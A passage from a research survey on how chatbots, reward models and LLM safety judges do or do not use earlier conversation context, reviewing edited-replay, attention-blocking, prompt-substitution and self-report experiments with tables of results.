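Li and colleagues ran such replays for 40 of the conversations with Qwen3-14B. For each of 219 edits, they also made an *unedited replay*, which kept the original reply at that point and had the model rewrite everything after it. Both versions therefore gave the model the same number of new chances at the task, and the edited replay could now do worse than the unedited one even on a task the model had originally failed.

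The edited version scored higher in 57 cases, lower in 35 and the same in 127. Its average advantage was 0.085, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. The edits therefore improved scores on average, but less consistently than the main results suggest. There were 1.6 helpful edits for every harmful one, compared with about three in the main analysis. The average gain was also smaller than the 0.148 in the main analysis, but the control may not explain the whole difference because the two figures come from different sets of conversations.

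Some of the 57 improvements are still due to chance, because each edited replay was compared with only one unedited replay. If chance improves and worsens results equally often, the excess of 22 cases, or 10% of the edits, is a better estimate of the net benefit than the 57.

The control doesn't provide a baseline for the two most striking figures, 63.7% and 48.4%. The baseline would be the share of conversations that improved in at least one unedited replay. The team had the replays to calculate this for the 40 conversations but reports only the average and the three counts. If 40% of failed conversations succeeded in at least one of six unedited replays, a rate of 48.4% with edits would be unremarkable, but if only 5% did, that rate would be strong evidence that single replies often decide the outcome.

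The team also replaced all the earlier replies in the 40 conversations. This raised the score by 0.358 compared with rerunning only the final reply after the unchanged history. The gain is much larger than the 0.027 in the full set because these conversations had all gone badly, so their histories were more likely to contain something harmful. It is also about four times the average gain from single edits, possibly because an error often appears in several replies and editing one leaves it in the others.

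In the repeat runs, 43 of 60 selected edits had the same kind of effect every time. These runs included only edited conversations, so they don't measure how often the same conversations would have succeeded without an edit. If unedited replays also succeed every time, an edit that was followed by success in three out of three runs made no difference to the outcome.

### Users who cannot react

Every replay reuses the user's original messages, so they can't respond to the changed replies. Suppose the model asked whether Jay wanted 60 snowballs in total, and the user wrote "Yes, exactly." Once "Acknowledged" replaces the question, nothing in the conversation shows what the user agreed to. If the model then fails, the lost information may be the cause, and the edit will look harmful for a reason that wouldn't arise with a live user.

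The mismatch between the recorded user messages and the model's replies can grow during Turn Surgery, because the model rewrites every later reply. The model may ask a question that the recorded user never answers, or the user may correct a mistake the new reply doesn't contain. An unedited replay has the same problem, because its later replies also differ from those the user saw. Comparing the two therefore removes some of the distortion, but not the part caused by replacing a question with "Acknowledged".

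Li and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as effects given the recorded messages. They measure the effect of keeping a reply in the history, which is what matters to someone deciding what text to send back to the model. They don't measure what would have happened if the model had written something else at the time. The user might have revealed the melting rate earlier after a better reply, or given up after a worse one.

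Because a language model played the user in the original conversations, researchers could let it respond after each edit, but its messages would add another source of variation. With GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, Laban and colleagues measured unreliability of about 31 points when the simulated user was also at temperature 0, and 51 points when the user's temperature was 1. Researchers would need several edited and several unedited continuations of each conversation to separate the effect of one reply from this variation.

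## Changing one fact the user stated

Replacing a whole reply changes many things at once. Dokme and Heck made much smaller changes to dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants, some as small as a single value such as a price range, and checked whether the model still used the value the user wanted. They tested eight open models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

### Two dialogues with different closing messages

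Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant, says which part of town it should be in, and then asks for an expensive one instead. The system replies that it has noted the change. In one version of the dialogue, the user's last message confirms the change, so the restaurant should be expensive. In the other, the user tells the system to keep the original price range, so it should be cheap. Both versions contain "cheap" and "expensive" in the same places, and only the last message determines which applies.

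The table shows the results for 480 pairs of this kind.

| Model | Single dialogues right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 2.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-8B | 46.3% | 21.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 25.8% |
| OLMo-32B | 68.9% | 41.0% |
| Mistral-24B | 78.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 75.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama-70B | 84.2% | 72.1% |

The four smallest models did no better than random guessing, which would get about 25% of pairs right. The larger models did much better, but even Llama-70B failed more than a quarter of the pairs, although it had only two values to choose between.

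### Blocking or replacing a value inside the model

Dokme and Heck also intervened inside the models to find out how a stated value reaches the reply. They took about 1,190 examples per model from MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues. In each example, the user had stated a value, such as "cheap" for a hotel, at least three turns earlier. They then blocked every later position from attending to that value. Unlike deletion, this leaves the value in the text, so it doesn't shorten the input or move the remaining text.

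Depending on the model, the models chose the right value in 47.3% to 60.5% of cases without the block and in 20.2% to 23.9% with it. Blocking other text of the same length, including some from the same message, changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The replies therefore depended on those particular words. Accuracy probably stayed above zero because some values are easy to guess. For example, there are only a few price ranges.

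The other intervention replaced the value. A model represents the text at each position as a long list of numbers. Dokme and Heck ran the model on a copy of the dialogue with a different value, such as "expensive", and saved the numbers at that word. They then ran the model on the original dialogue and, at an early layer, overwrote the numbers for "cheap" with the saved ones. The prompt still contained the word "cheap", but from that layer on, the model used the representation of "expensive".

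Before the replacement, the models produced the substituted value in 8.5% to 12.3% of cases. Afterwards they did so in 57.5% to 67.0%, and they produced the value the user had stated in at most 11.3%. Inserting random numbers or the representation of an unrelated value weakened the models' preference for the stated value but didn't reverse it.

This is close to a one-fact edit, and rewriting the user's message would probably have had a similar effect. The intervention also suggests that the value influences the reply mainly through the place where the user stated it.

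### Values the user has withdrawn

A stated value should matter much less once the user has withdrawn it. To test this, Dokme and Heck took 214 paired dialogues and blocked attention to the original value, "cheap" in the example, in both versions. They measured how much the block changed

log P(cheap) − log P(expensive)

where P is the probability the model gives to each value. Averaged over the eight models, the block lowered this difference by 14.66 when the user had kept "cheap" and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it with "expensive". The closing message therefore reduced the influence of the withdrawn value, but it didn't remove that influence in any of the models.

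A fall of 6.31 divides the odds of "cheap" against "expensive" by about 550, but it may not affect the reply. If "cheap" had one chance in a thousand, the block would reduce that to about one in 550,000, and the model would almost always choose "expensive" either way. Some remaining influence is also expected because the block hides the only place where "cheap" appears. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) studied 26 models and found that putting a sentence in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it, even if it is false or irrelevant. For example, a model with "Paris is part of France" in its prompt is more likely to answer with that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. The effect is weaker in larger models.

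Mistakes in full conversations with a simulated user are better evidence that withdrawn values cause errors. Dokme and Heck found that after the user changed a value, Qwen-7B still searched for the old one in 29 of 753 cases (4%) and Llama-8B in 121 of 884 (14%). When the researchers blocked attention to the old value and had the model write the search again, it used the new value in 17 of the 29 cases and 47 of the 121. Blocking random text of the same length corrected only 3 and 8. Like the unedited replays in Turn Surgery, this control shows how many errors disappear without the edit being tested.

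In the errors that the block corrected, hiding the old value changed the model's search, so the search depended on something the user had said but no longer wanted. A test that checks only whether a stated value affects the reply would count these errors as successes. The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for Qwen-7B. Replacing the representation of a value raised the model's production of the substituted value from 12% to 60%, yet it got only 2.7% of the pairs right.

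The influence of an old value can also last for several turns. In another collection of dialogues, all eight models depended more on the new value than on the old one immediately after a change. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the user's original mention of the old value. Those four hadn't necessarily gone back to the old value, because the researchers blocked only the original mentions and later messages could repeat the new value.

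### Rejected changes and long logs in newer models

Newer models also have trouble with withdrawn information. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts 414 of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split across several messages. In one task, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then accepts or rejects the change. The right total is $150 if the user accepts it and $300 if not. The table shows average accuracy over eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

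| What the user does | Task given over several messages | Task given in one message |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 55.4% | 91.7% |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | 51.0% | – |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% | 85.1% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% | 84.2% |

Proposing a change and then rejecting it doesn't alter the task, but it lowered accuracy by 8.1 points when the task came in several messages. More than half of this drop also occurred when the user just asked for clarification, so only the other 3.6 points can be due to the rejected proposal itself. When the task came in a single message, with no extra turns, a rejected proposal still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

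The averages hide large differences between models. On maths problems given over several messages, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 77% to 62% after a rejected change, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at 65%. The averages also put only loose limits on pair accuracy, which is how often a model was right both when the user accepted a change and when the user rejected the same one. With averages of 49.9% and 47.4%, pair accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 47%.

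Longer records are harder still. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse or a software project and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's other replies reached the length limit. When the researchers supplied only the current state, both models answered all 40 correctly, so the difficulty was working out which entries still applied.

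The same team found that a model can give an old value even when its internal state contains information about the current one. In one conversation, a user preferred visual learning, switched to reading, and later mentioned that "visual" no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B still answered "visual". The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the current value from the model's internal state as it answered. When Qwen gave an old value, the classifier assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%.

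Dokme and Heck had much less success with a similar method. Their classifiers chose between two values and were right only 51% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two teams used different dialogues and read different layers, and Dokme and Heck also tested their classifiers on a type of closing message missing from the training data. It therefore isn't clear how generally a model's internal state identifies the current value. Even where a classifier can read the value, the model may not use it.

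Models can also react too strongly when a user withdraws something. In an example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), the user asks for the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and the highest score. When the user withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right answer because of the score. Models often failed to keep such answers, although reasoning briefly before answering helped many of them.

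### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A booking system has no information about a user's price range until the user states it. A statement about general knowledge, however, may contradict what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. It used about 47,000 combinations of 218 countries and false capitals, and recorded whether the model gave the false capital or the real one.

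On average, the models gave the real capital 30% of the time. Larger models tended to do this more often, but the wording of the question could matter more than the model. Qwen3-14B never favoured the real capital when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words about another country. Testing a single wording therefore can't reliably show whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory.

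Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the false statement to a true one by adding "not", as in "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model they tested, with 160 million parameters, favoured the false capital over the real one in 96% of cases without "not" and 97% with it. The prompt strongly affected this model's answer, but whether the statement was true or false made almost no difference. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, adding "not" lowered the figure from 51% to 9%.

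These results may not carry over to chat programs. The researchers gave every model plain text without the markers that normally separate the user's messages from the model's, and they examined at most ten tokens of each reply. Some small models had also memorized few facts that a false statement could contradict. On questions about who wrote a book, several of them gave no right answers even without a false statement in the prompt.

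A model is sometimes right to follow the prompt over what it learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained while Argentina were football world champions. If the prompt says that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model should use this newer information. But it should not accept a false claim planted in a document to mislead it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) adds that the right behaviour can depend on whether the task is to answer only from a document or from the model's own knowledge.

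A fixed rule for choosing between the supplied text and the model's memory therefore won't work. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that methods that always follow the text collapse when it is wrong, while a method that puts memory first gains nothing when the text is right. The paper proposes a setting for how far to trust the text, but this helps only if the model already knows something about the subject.

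Tests of context dependence are easier to interpret when they change facts that only the user can supply. When a user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, the user is normally the best available source, and the model has no knowledge of her that could contradict this. But the same user has no special authority on the capital of Poland, unless the conversation is about a novel in which London is the capital.

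When the changed fact is public, a model can answer from memory and still take the user's statement into account. For example, if the user misstates the capital of Poland, the model might reply that it is Warsaw and point out the error. That reply depends on the user's statement because it includes a correction of it.

### Asking a model what it relied on

Asking a model which parts of the conversation influenced its reply would be much easier than editing them one at a time. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with measurements, using four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and three sets of questions. They deleted one earlier word from a model's reasoning partway through a problem and checked whether its most probable next token changed. When it did, they asked the same model whether deleting that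 word would change the next word.

The models wrongly answered "no" for 10.7% to 79.7% of these words, depending on the model and the questions. In one case, deleting an "and" 17 words earlier changed the most probable next word from "complete" to "significant", but the model answered that "and" made no difference. The researchers compared probabilities directly, so resampling noise can't explain such changes. However, the two words had been almost equally likely, at 14.4% and 12.1%, and it is hard to predict which small edits will change the order of two such close probabilities.

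Jiang and colleagues also deleted words from the question and measured the effect on the probability of the whole response. When a word had a substantial effect, the models denied that the response depended on it in 9.1% to 68.0% of cases. These figures are harder to interpret because the team told the models in the instructions that words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. They acknowledge that this encouraged "no" answers and that they didn't try a more neutral wording. A word can also change the probability of a response without changing the response's content.

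The models may have been judging whether a word looked relevant to the problem. Three of the researchers examined 150 words whose influence Qwen-3.5-4B had denied and considered 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. When GPT-5.6, a Gemini model and people answered the same question about the words, their answers also agreed fairly well with each model's own. Jiang and colleagues take this agreement as support for the models' judgments. But the outsiders saw only the text, so the agreement also suggests that a model's report may contain little more than an outsider could work out by reading the conversation.

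The reports were still useful for judging relevance. When the researchers suppressed the most influential word that Qwen-3.5-4B had labelled irrelevant, the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. Suppressing the most influential word regardless of its label lowered accuracy to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed to solve the problem.

Models can also underestimate the effect of removing an entire input. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked vision-language models to predict how their answers would change without one of their inputs, and then withheld it. The predictions depended heavily on how the researchers asked. On one dataset, the median predicted change rose from 10.3% to 32.0% when the researchers removed a hint that the answer might well stay the same. But in 52 of 64 comparisons with alternative wordings, the answers changed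 more often than the models had predicted, and they changed less often in only 4.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. Larger models were much more likely to succeed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations helped people predict how those models would answer changed questions.

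Most of the words that Jiang and colleagues suppressed were function words such as connectives and pronouns, so their results are weaker evidence about reports on facts such as an allergy. But a model that has recommended meringues could claim to have considered the user's nut allergy just because the allergy is in the conversation and the claim sounds plausible. The claim implies that the model would have recommended something else if the user had stated an egg allergy instead. We can test this by changing the allergy in the conversation and running the edited version several times.

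## Whether graders read the conversation

In Borchers and Shou's tutoring study, the highest-rated model's replies did not change significantly when the researchers removed the student's mistakes. The ratings may be deserved, since open questions can be good teaching, but a high rating may also mean that the grader takes little account of the conversation. Researchers can test a grader as they test a chatbot, by changing the text that comes before the reply. For a grader, they keep the reply fixed and check whether the score changes as it should.

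### Scores for early chatbots

Some of the oldest automatic scores don't use the conversation at all. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply, usually one that a person wrote. If the reference is "Make the meringues", the dangerous reply "Make the biscuits" shares two of its three words, while "Choose the ones without nuts" shares only "the". *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared such scores with people's ratings of replies on Twitter and in technical support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, correlated very weakly with the ratings, if at all. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one in a billion. A few measures correlated weakly with the ratings on Twitter, but none correlated significantly with those on the Ubuntu chats.

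*RUBER* (2017) introduced a score that depends only partly on a reference reply. A small neural network receives a message and a reply and estimates how well they go together. It learns from real pairs and from pairs with a random reply swapped in, so nobody has to rate examples. As *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) explains, RUBER combines this estimate with the reply's similarity to a reference, for instance by averaging the two. The combined score agreed with human ratings almost as well as people agreed with one another. But the network receives only the message that the reply answers, so it can't detect a conflict with anything earlier.

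MaUde, the metric introduced in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (2020), does without a reference altogether. It also learns to distinguish real replies from replacements. Suppose that half the training examples contain the real reply r to a context c and the other half contain a random reply. The best possible estimate that a reply is real is

D(c,r) = p(r|c) / [p(r|c) + p(r)]

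and therefore

log [D / (1 − D)] = log p(r|c) − log p(r)

The right-hand side is pointwise mutual information, which researchers also use to measure context dependence. So in theory, this training produces a good test of whether a reply belongs to its conversation. A generic reply, which is about equally likely after any message, would get a D of about one half.

A network can do well at this task by checking only the topic. After a question about almond biscuits and meringues, a random reply about a bicycle chain is easy to reject. Suppose one random reply in a hundred is about the right subject. A network that compares subjects will recognize 99% of the replacements, and learning anything subtler can help with only the remaining 1%. Very few training examples would teach the network that "Make the almond biscuits" is a bad answer for someone with a nut allergy.

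The kind of bad reply used in training therefore matters. The MaUde team trained versions only on bad replies with damaged wording, such as scrambled word order, or only on those with unsuitable meaning. Each version separated good replies from bad less well than a version trained on both kinds, and training only on damaged wording made the metric worse at detecting unsuitable meaning. A later metric, DEAM, which *FineD-Eval* (2022) describes, is trained on dialogues with deliberate contradictions, irrelevant remarks and confused references to people or things. These are closer to the mistakes a coherent chatbot might make.

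### Why Google added specificity

Human graders can also reward generic replies. Crowd workers rated GenericBot's "I don't know" and "ok" sensible more often than DialoGPT's replies. Adiwardana and colleagues, who were developing Google's chatbot Meena, therefore added the question about specificity. They averaged the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific to get a *sensibleness and specificity average*, or SSA. It was 35% for GenericBot, 51% for DialoGPT, 79% for the full version of Meena and 86% for people.

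People's replies were sensible 97% of the time, and their average score for sensibleness and specificity was 86%, so about 75% were specific. The other quarter were either generic or not sensible, and a generic reply isn't always a fault. Specificity is also harder to judge. Workers agreed on it 66% of the time, compared with 76% for sensibleness.

SSA penalizes generic replies, but a reply can be specific to the last message without depending on anything before it. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" counts as a specific reply to "I love tennis", whatever the speakers discussed earlier. The fixed test set was a weak test of this, because 315 of its 1,477 conversations (21%) had only one message and the rest had two or three.

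### Removing or replacing a maths question

Reward models now do much of the grading. One common use is *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models need the question to choose between solutions to maths problems. The ideal score for a solution y to a question x is

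r(x,y) = P(y is correct | x)

so a reward model should in principle take account of both.

The team tested four reward models. Two from the Skywork series chose between solutions written by a strong maths model with 7 billion parameters. Two based on Llama chose between solutions written by a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters. One of the Llama models was an *outcome* reward model, trained to judge whole solutions, and the other was a *process* reward model, trained to judge each step. For the process model, the team used the score for the last step.

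In the change the paper calls "question shuffling", the team swapped questions between problems, so that each solution appeared with the question from a different problem. For example, a solution about snowballs might follow a question about train times. The wording of each question stayed intact, though the name could suggest otherwise.

The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

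| What the reward model received | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama outcome, N = 8 | Llama process, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
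| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Two of the Skywork 7B averages differ from those in the paper. The paper gives 64.5 for the first half of the solution and 64.7 for the wrong question, but its results for the four sets of problems average 65.5 and 64.5, respectively.

Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor. That fits the Skywork models, which lost 0.4 and 0.2 points. But selection had improved their results by only 2.1 and 3.0 points, so there was little to lose. The Llama models lost 3.0 and 1.9 points, or 29% and 23% of the benefit of selection.

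The wrong question hurt the Llama models' choices far more, making them slightly worse than taking a single solution with no selection. For Skywork 1.5B, cutting the second half of the solution did more harm than the wrong question.

### Why removal and replacement give different results

A worked solution usually repeats the facts it needs from the question. If one begins "Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses 8" and then subtracts 8 from 20 to get 14, a grader can see the mistake without the question. All N solutions also answer the same question, so the grader has to find the one with the fewest mistakes, and the question may add little to that comparison.

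The wrong question adds information that conflicts with every solution. If the question is about trains, every solution about snowballs is wrong, and the ideal grader would score them all close to zero. It would have no reason to prefer any of them, so its choice would be no better than chance. The Llama models' fall to roughly 24% is therefore evidence that they did use the question.

Xu and colleagues instead conclude that reward models prioritize structural consistency over understanding how the solution follows from the question. But a solution must match its question to be correct, so a grader should react to a mismatch.

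Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of a fault. They measured how much Skywork 1.5B's score for a solution changed after each alteration to the question, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question changed scores least, substituting the wrong question changed them moderately, and replacing the numbers in the right question with random ones changed them most. An ideal grader would give a very low score after either of the last two changes, because the solution no longer answers the question. There is no obvious reason for a few wrong numbers to affect its score more than an entirely different problem. A model that mainly checks whether the numbers match could behave this way.

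Both removal and replacement of the question are needed. Removal alone would not distinguish a grader that ignores the question from one that uses it only to look for conflicts, because both would be largely unaffected. Replacing the question with a wrong one would distinguish them, because only the second grader would react. But replacement alone would not show how much the right question helps a grader choose between solutions.

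The experiment also leaves out the case that matters most for unresponsive replies, a correct solution to the wrong problem, because the model wrote every solution for the right question. A more direct test would add such a solution to the N candidates, since a grader without the question would have no grounds for rejecting it.

### Eight ways to score a reply

Chat replies may depend on the prompt more than maths solutions do. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) mainly studied how well reward models select good replies from a collection covering many prompts. They also scored the same replies with several kinds of replacement prompt.

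The table shows results for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a set of 519 prompts with two replies each. The penalty is the average fall in score, in standard deviations of the original scores. The percentage is how often a reply scored higher with its own prompt than with every replacement. Guessing would give 20% with four replacements and 25% with three.

| Condition | What the reward model received | Result across the six models |
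|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | The reply with its own prompt | Baseline |
| Random prompt | The reply with four prompts from elsewhere | Penalty 1.09–3.65; own prompt highest in 88–99% |
| Nearest prompt | The reply with the four prompts most similar in wording or meaning | Penalty 1.16–3.38; own prompt highest in 88–98% |
| Length-matched prompt | The reply with four random prompts of nearly the same length | Penalty 1.06–3.65; own prompt highest in 88–99% |
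| Related task | The reply with three prompts on a related subject that ask for something else | Penalty 1.08–2.55; own prompt highest in 94–97% |
| Paraphrase | The reply with three rewordings of its own prompt | Score moved up or down by 0.12–0.23 |
| Generic prompt | The reply with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." | 44–59% of the variation in scores lay between prompts, compared with 34–64% originally |
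| Prompt only | The original prompt with a fixed polite reply | Correlation with the prompt's average score from −0.30 to 0.40 |

These reward models clearly used the prompt. The paraphrases serve as a baseline, as repeated runs do in tests of chatbots. Even for Tulu 3, the model with the smallest penalties, replacing the prompt with a random one lowered scores by 1.09 standard deviations, while paraphrasing it moved them by 0.14. The length-matched prompts gave almost the same penalties as the random ones, so length doesn't explain the effect.

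The original prompt might also score highest because the reward model rates it highly whatever the reply. To check this, the researchers replaced every reply with the same polite sentence thanking the user and promising to help. The original prompt then beat four random ones 19% to 21% of the time, as expected by chance. Two models still scored the original higher than related tasks more often than chance, at 43% and 47%, so part of their preference for the original over related tasks did not depend on the reply.

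A random prompt is an easy test, as a random reply was in training RUBER, because the mismatch in topic is enough to detect it. The related tasks were harder, and most of the penalties were smaller. In another experiment, the team used 170 to 199 prompts and replaced each with a question about only part of the original request. The penalties fell to between 0.70 and 1.29, and the original prompt scored higher only 69% to 79% of the time. An answer to a whole question may also be a good answer to part of it, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

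### Whether the scores still agree with people

A fall in score shows that the prompt affects the score, but not that it makes the score more accurate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared the scores with human ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer, an older collection, using 378 prompts with four replies each. Each figure below is the number of standard deviations by which a reward model's score rises when the human rating rises by one standard deviation, comparing replies to the same prompt.

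| Reward model | Own prompt | Generic prompt | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

When the prompt was replaced with "Please respond." or a similar instruction, three of the six models no longer gave higher scores to the replies that people preferred. The loss was smaller on HelpSteer2, but all six models still did worse. This effect is much larger than the one Xu and colleagues found when they removed maths questions. One likely reason is that a chat reply often doesn't repeat the request. A recipe for almond biscuits may be well written, but only the prompt can show that the user asked for something without nuts. The two studies also used different reward models, and a fixed instruction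 is an unusual input that could disturb the scores in other ways.

The same data show that the share of score variation lying between prompts can stay similar even when changing the prompt affects the scores. In HelpSteer, this share was 56% for Skywork V2 with the original prompts and 61% with the generic prompt. But the correlation between each prompt's average score in the two conditions was only 0.11, so the model now favoured the replies to quite different prompts. The researchers also gave the generic prompt to two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the share changed by about 6 percentage points or less. As the Skywork V2 result shows, such a small change doesn't establish whether those judges used the prompt.

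For 163 multi-turn prompts, the researchers removed the history and kept only the user's last message. The score of the final reply moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 reward models and LLM judges. Removing only the assistant's earlier messages moved it by 0.28 to 0.60 for 16 of them and by 1.40 for DPA. The scores therefore depended on the history, but these are absolute changes, so they don't show whether the history made the scores better. They also didn't test replacing the history with other text of the same length.

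A small formatting mistake can greatly change these results. Leaving out the marker that normally ends the text reduced Skywork V2's penalty for a random prompt from 3.16 to 0.51. A tester who made this mistake could wrongly conclude that the prompt had little effect on the model's scores.

### Reacting to the wrong part of the prompt

A reward model's scores can also depend on something they shouldn't. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. When that difference was irrelevant to the task, a Skywork reward model still gave the same reply a higher score if the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

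Such scores are hard to compare because of how developers usually train reward models. The training gives the model a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ to the same prompt x, and minimizes

−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, so nothing in the training fixes how high the scores for one prompt should be compared with those for another. A reply might lose a point under a different prompt just because all replies to that prompt score a point lower.

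Demir and colleagues avoid this by scoring the replies to both prompts under the same prompt, after changing words such as "she" and "he" to match. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use random prompts, most of the problem should average out because each prompt serves as both an original and a replacement. It may not average out with related tasks, so the fixed-reply control is useful there.

The problem could also have affected the maths experiment. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether all N solutions to a problem were paired with the same wrong question. If they weren't, the choice between solutions would partly reflect which question each was given. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that changing the wrong prompt for a fixed reply moved the score about as much as changing the reply did. The Llama models were trained differently from the ones in that study, but if the choice of wrong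 question affected their scores in a similar way, their fall to chance would be weaker evidence that they had detected the mismatch.

### Whether safety judges use an explanation

LLM judges receive instructions and background information, but their verdicts may not depend on them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models on labeling users' requests safe or unsafe. Three were specially trained for this task, and the others included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

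The researchers commissioned 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, near the end of the training data for many of the judges. Annotators wrote a short explanation of each new term. For example, one request used the sports slang "learn Chinese", which is said to a player who is doing badly and means he may end up with a team in China. Each judge received the request alone, with the right explanation, or with an explanation from another request.

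The right explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests they caught with the share of their warnings that were correct. The wrong explanation made no notable difference. Both explanations lengthen the prompt, so the improvement came from the content of the right one. The effect varied widely between judges. The F1 score of the open model GPT-OSS rose by 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the right explanation.

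On a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations gave no consistent benefit. About half of these requests involved local knowledge, but Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges already had it. They were surprised that the judges kept the same verdict on over 70% of these requests.

This percentage means little on its own, because an explanation shouldn't change a verdict that is already right. The judges were right about two-thirds of the time without an explanation, measured as the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe requests. A judge that corrected every mistake would still keep roughly two-thirds of its verdicts. The judges' scores didn't consistently improve with explanations, which is better evidence that they made little use of them.

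The judges that changed their verdicts most often after a relevant explanation also tended to change them most often after an irrelevant one, so changing many verdicts isn't a sign of understanding either. Nemotron, one of the specialist safety judges, changed its verdicts most often in all four comparisons.

The team also varied the definition of "unsafe". Removing it changed accuracy by at most 0.02, much as removing the question had little effect on some reward models. The judges may have ignored the definition, or it may have matched what they had already learned in training. To find out which, the team changed what counted as unsafe. One version made all mentions of self-harm safe and all mentions of sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average.

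The judges could follow an unfamiliar definition when it didn't conflict with their training. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most correctly labelled over 95% of texts about sports and other subjects. They also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers called the two labels "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety. But this rewording lowered accuracy from 68% to 49% on replies in the multilingual set, under a definition that made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe.

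### The replies such a grader cannot detect

A grader whose score depends only on the reply can't detect when the reply ignores the question, because it would give the same score whatever the question was. The grader might still reward clear writing, correct arithmetic or good manners. It would also tend to reward the kind of safe answers that scored well on VisDial, since these rarely contain anything visibly wrong.

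A grader can fail in this way even if its score changes with the conversation. Suppose that its score for a reply y after a conversation x is

r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y)

The first term could be large, so that scores after a conversation about a nut allergy are much higher than scores after one about an egg allergy. But when the grader compares meringues with almond biscuits, the first term cancels:

r(x,meringues) − r(x,biscuits) = b(meringues) − b(biscuits)

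The difference is the same after both conversations, so the grader prefers the same dessert whichever allergy the user has, and its pair accuracy is zero. If the grader prefers meringues, a chatbot that uses it to select replies will recommend meringues to a user with an egg allergy, even if the chatbot also wrote a suitable reply about biscuits.

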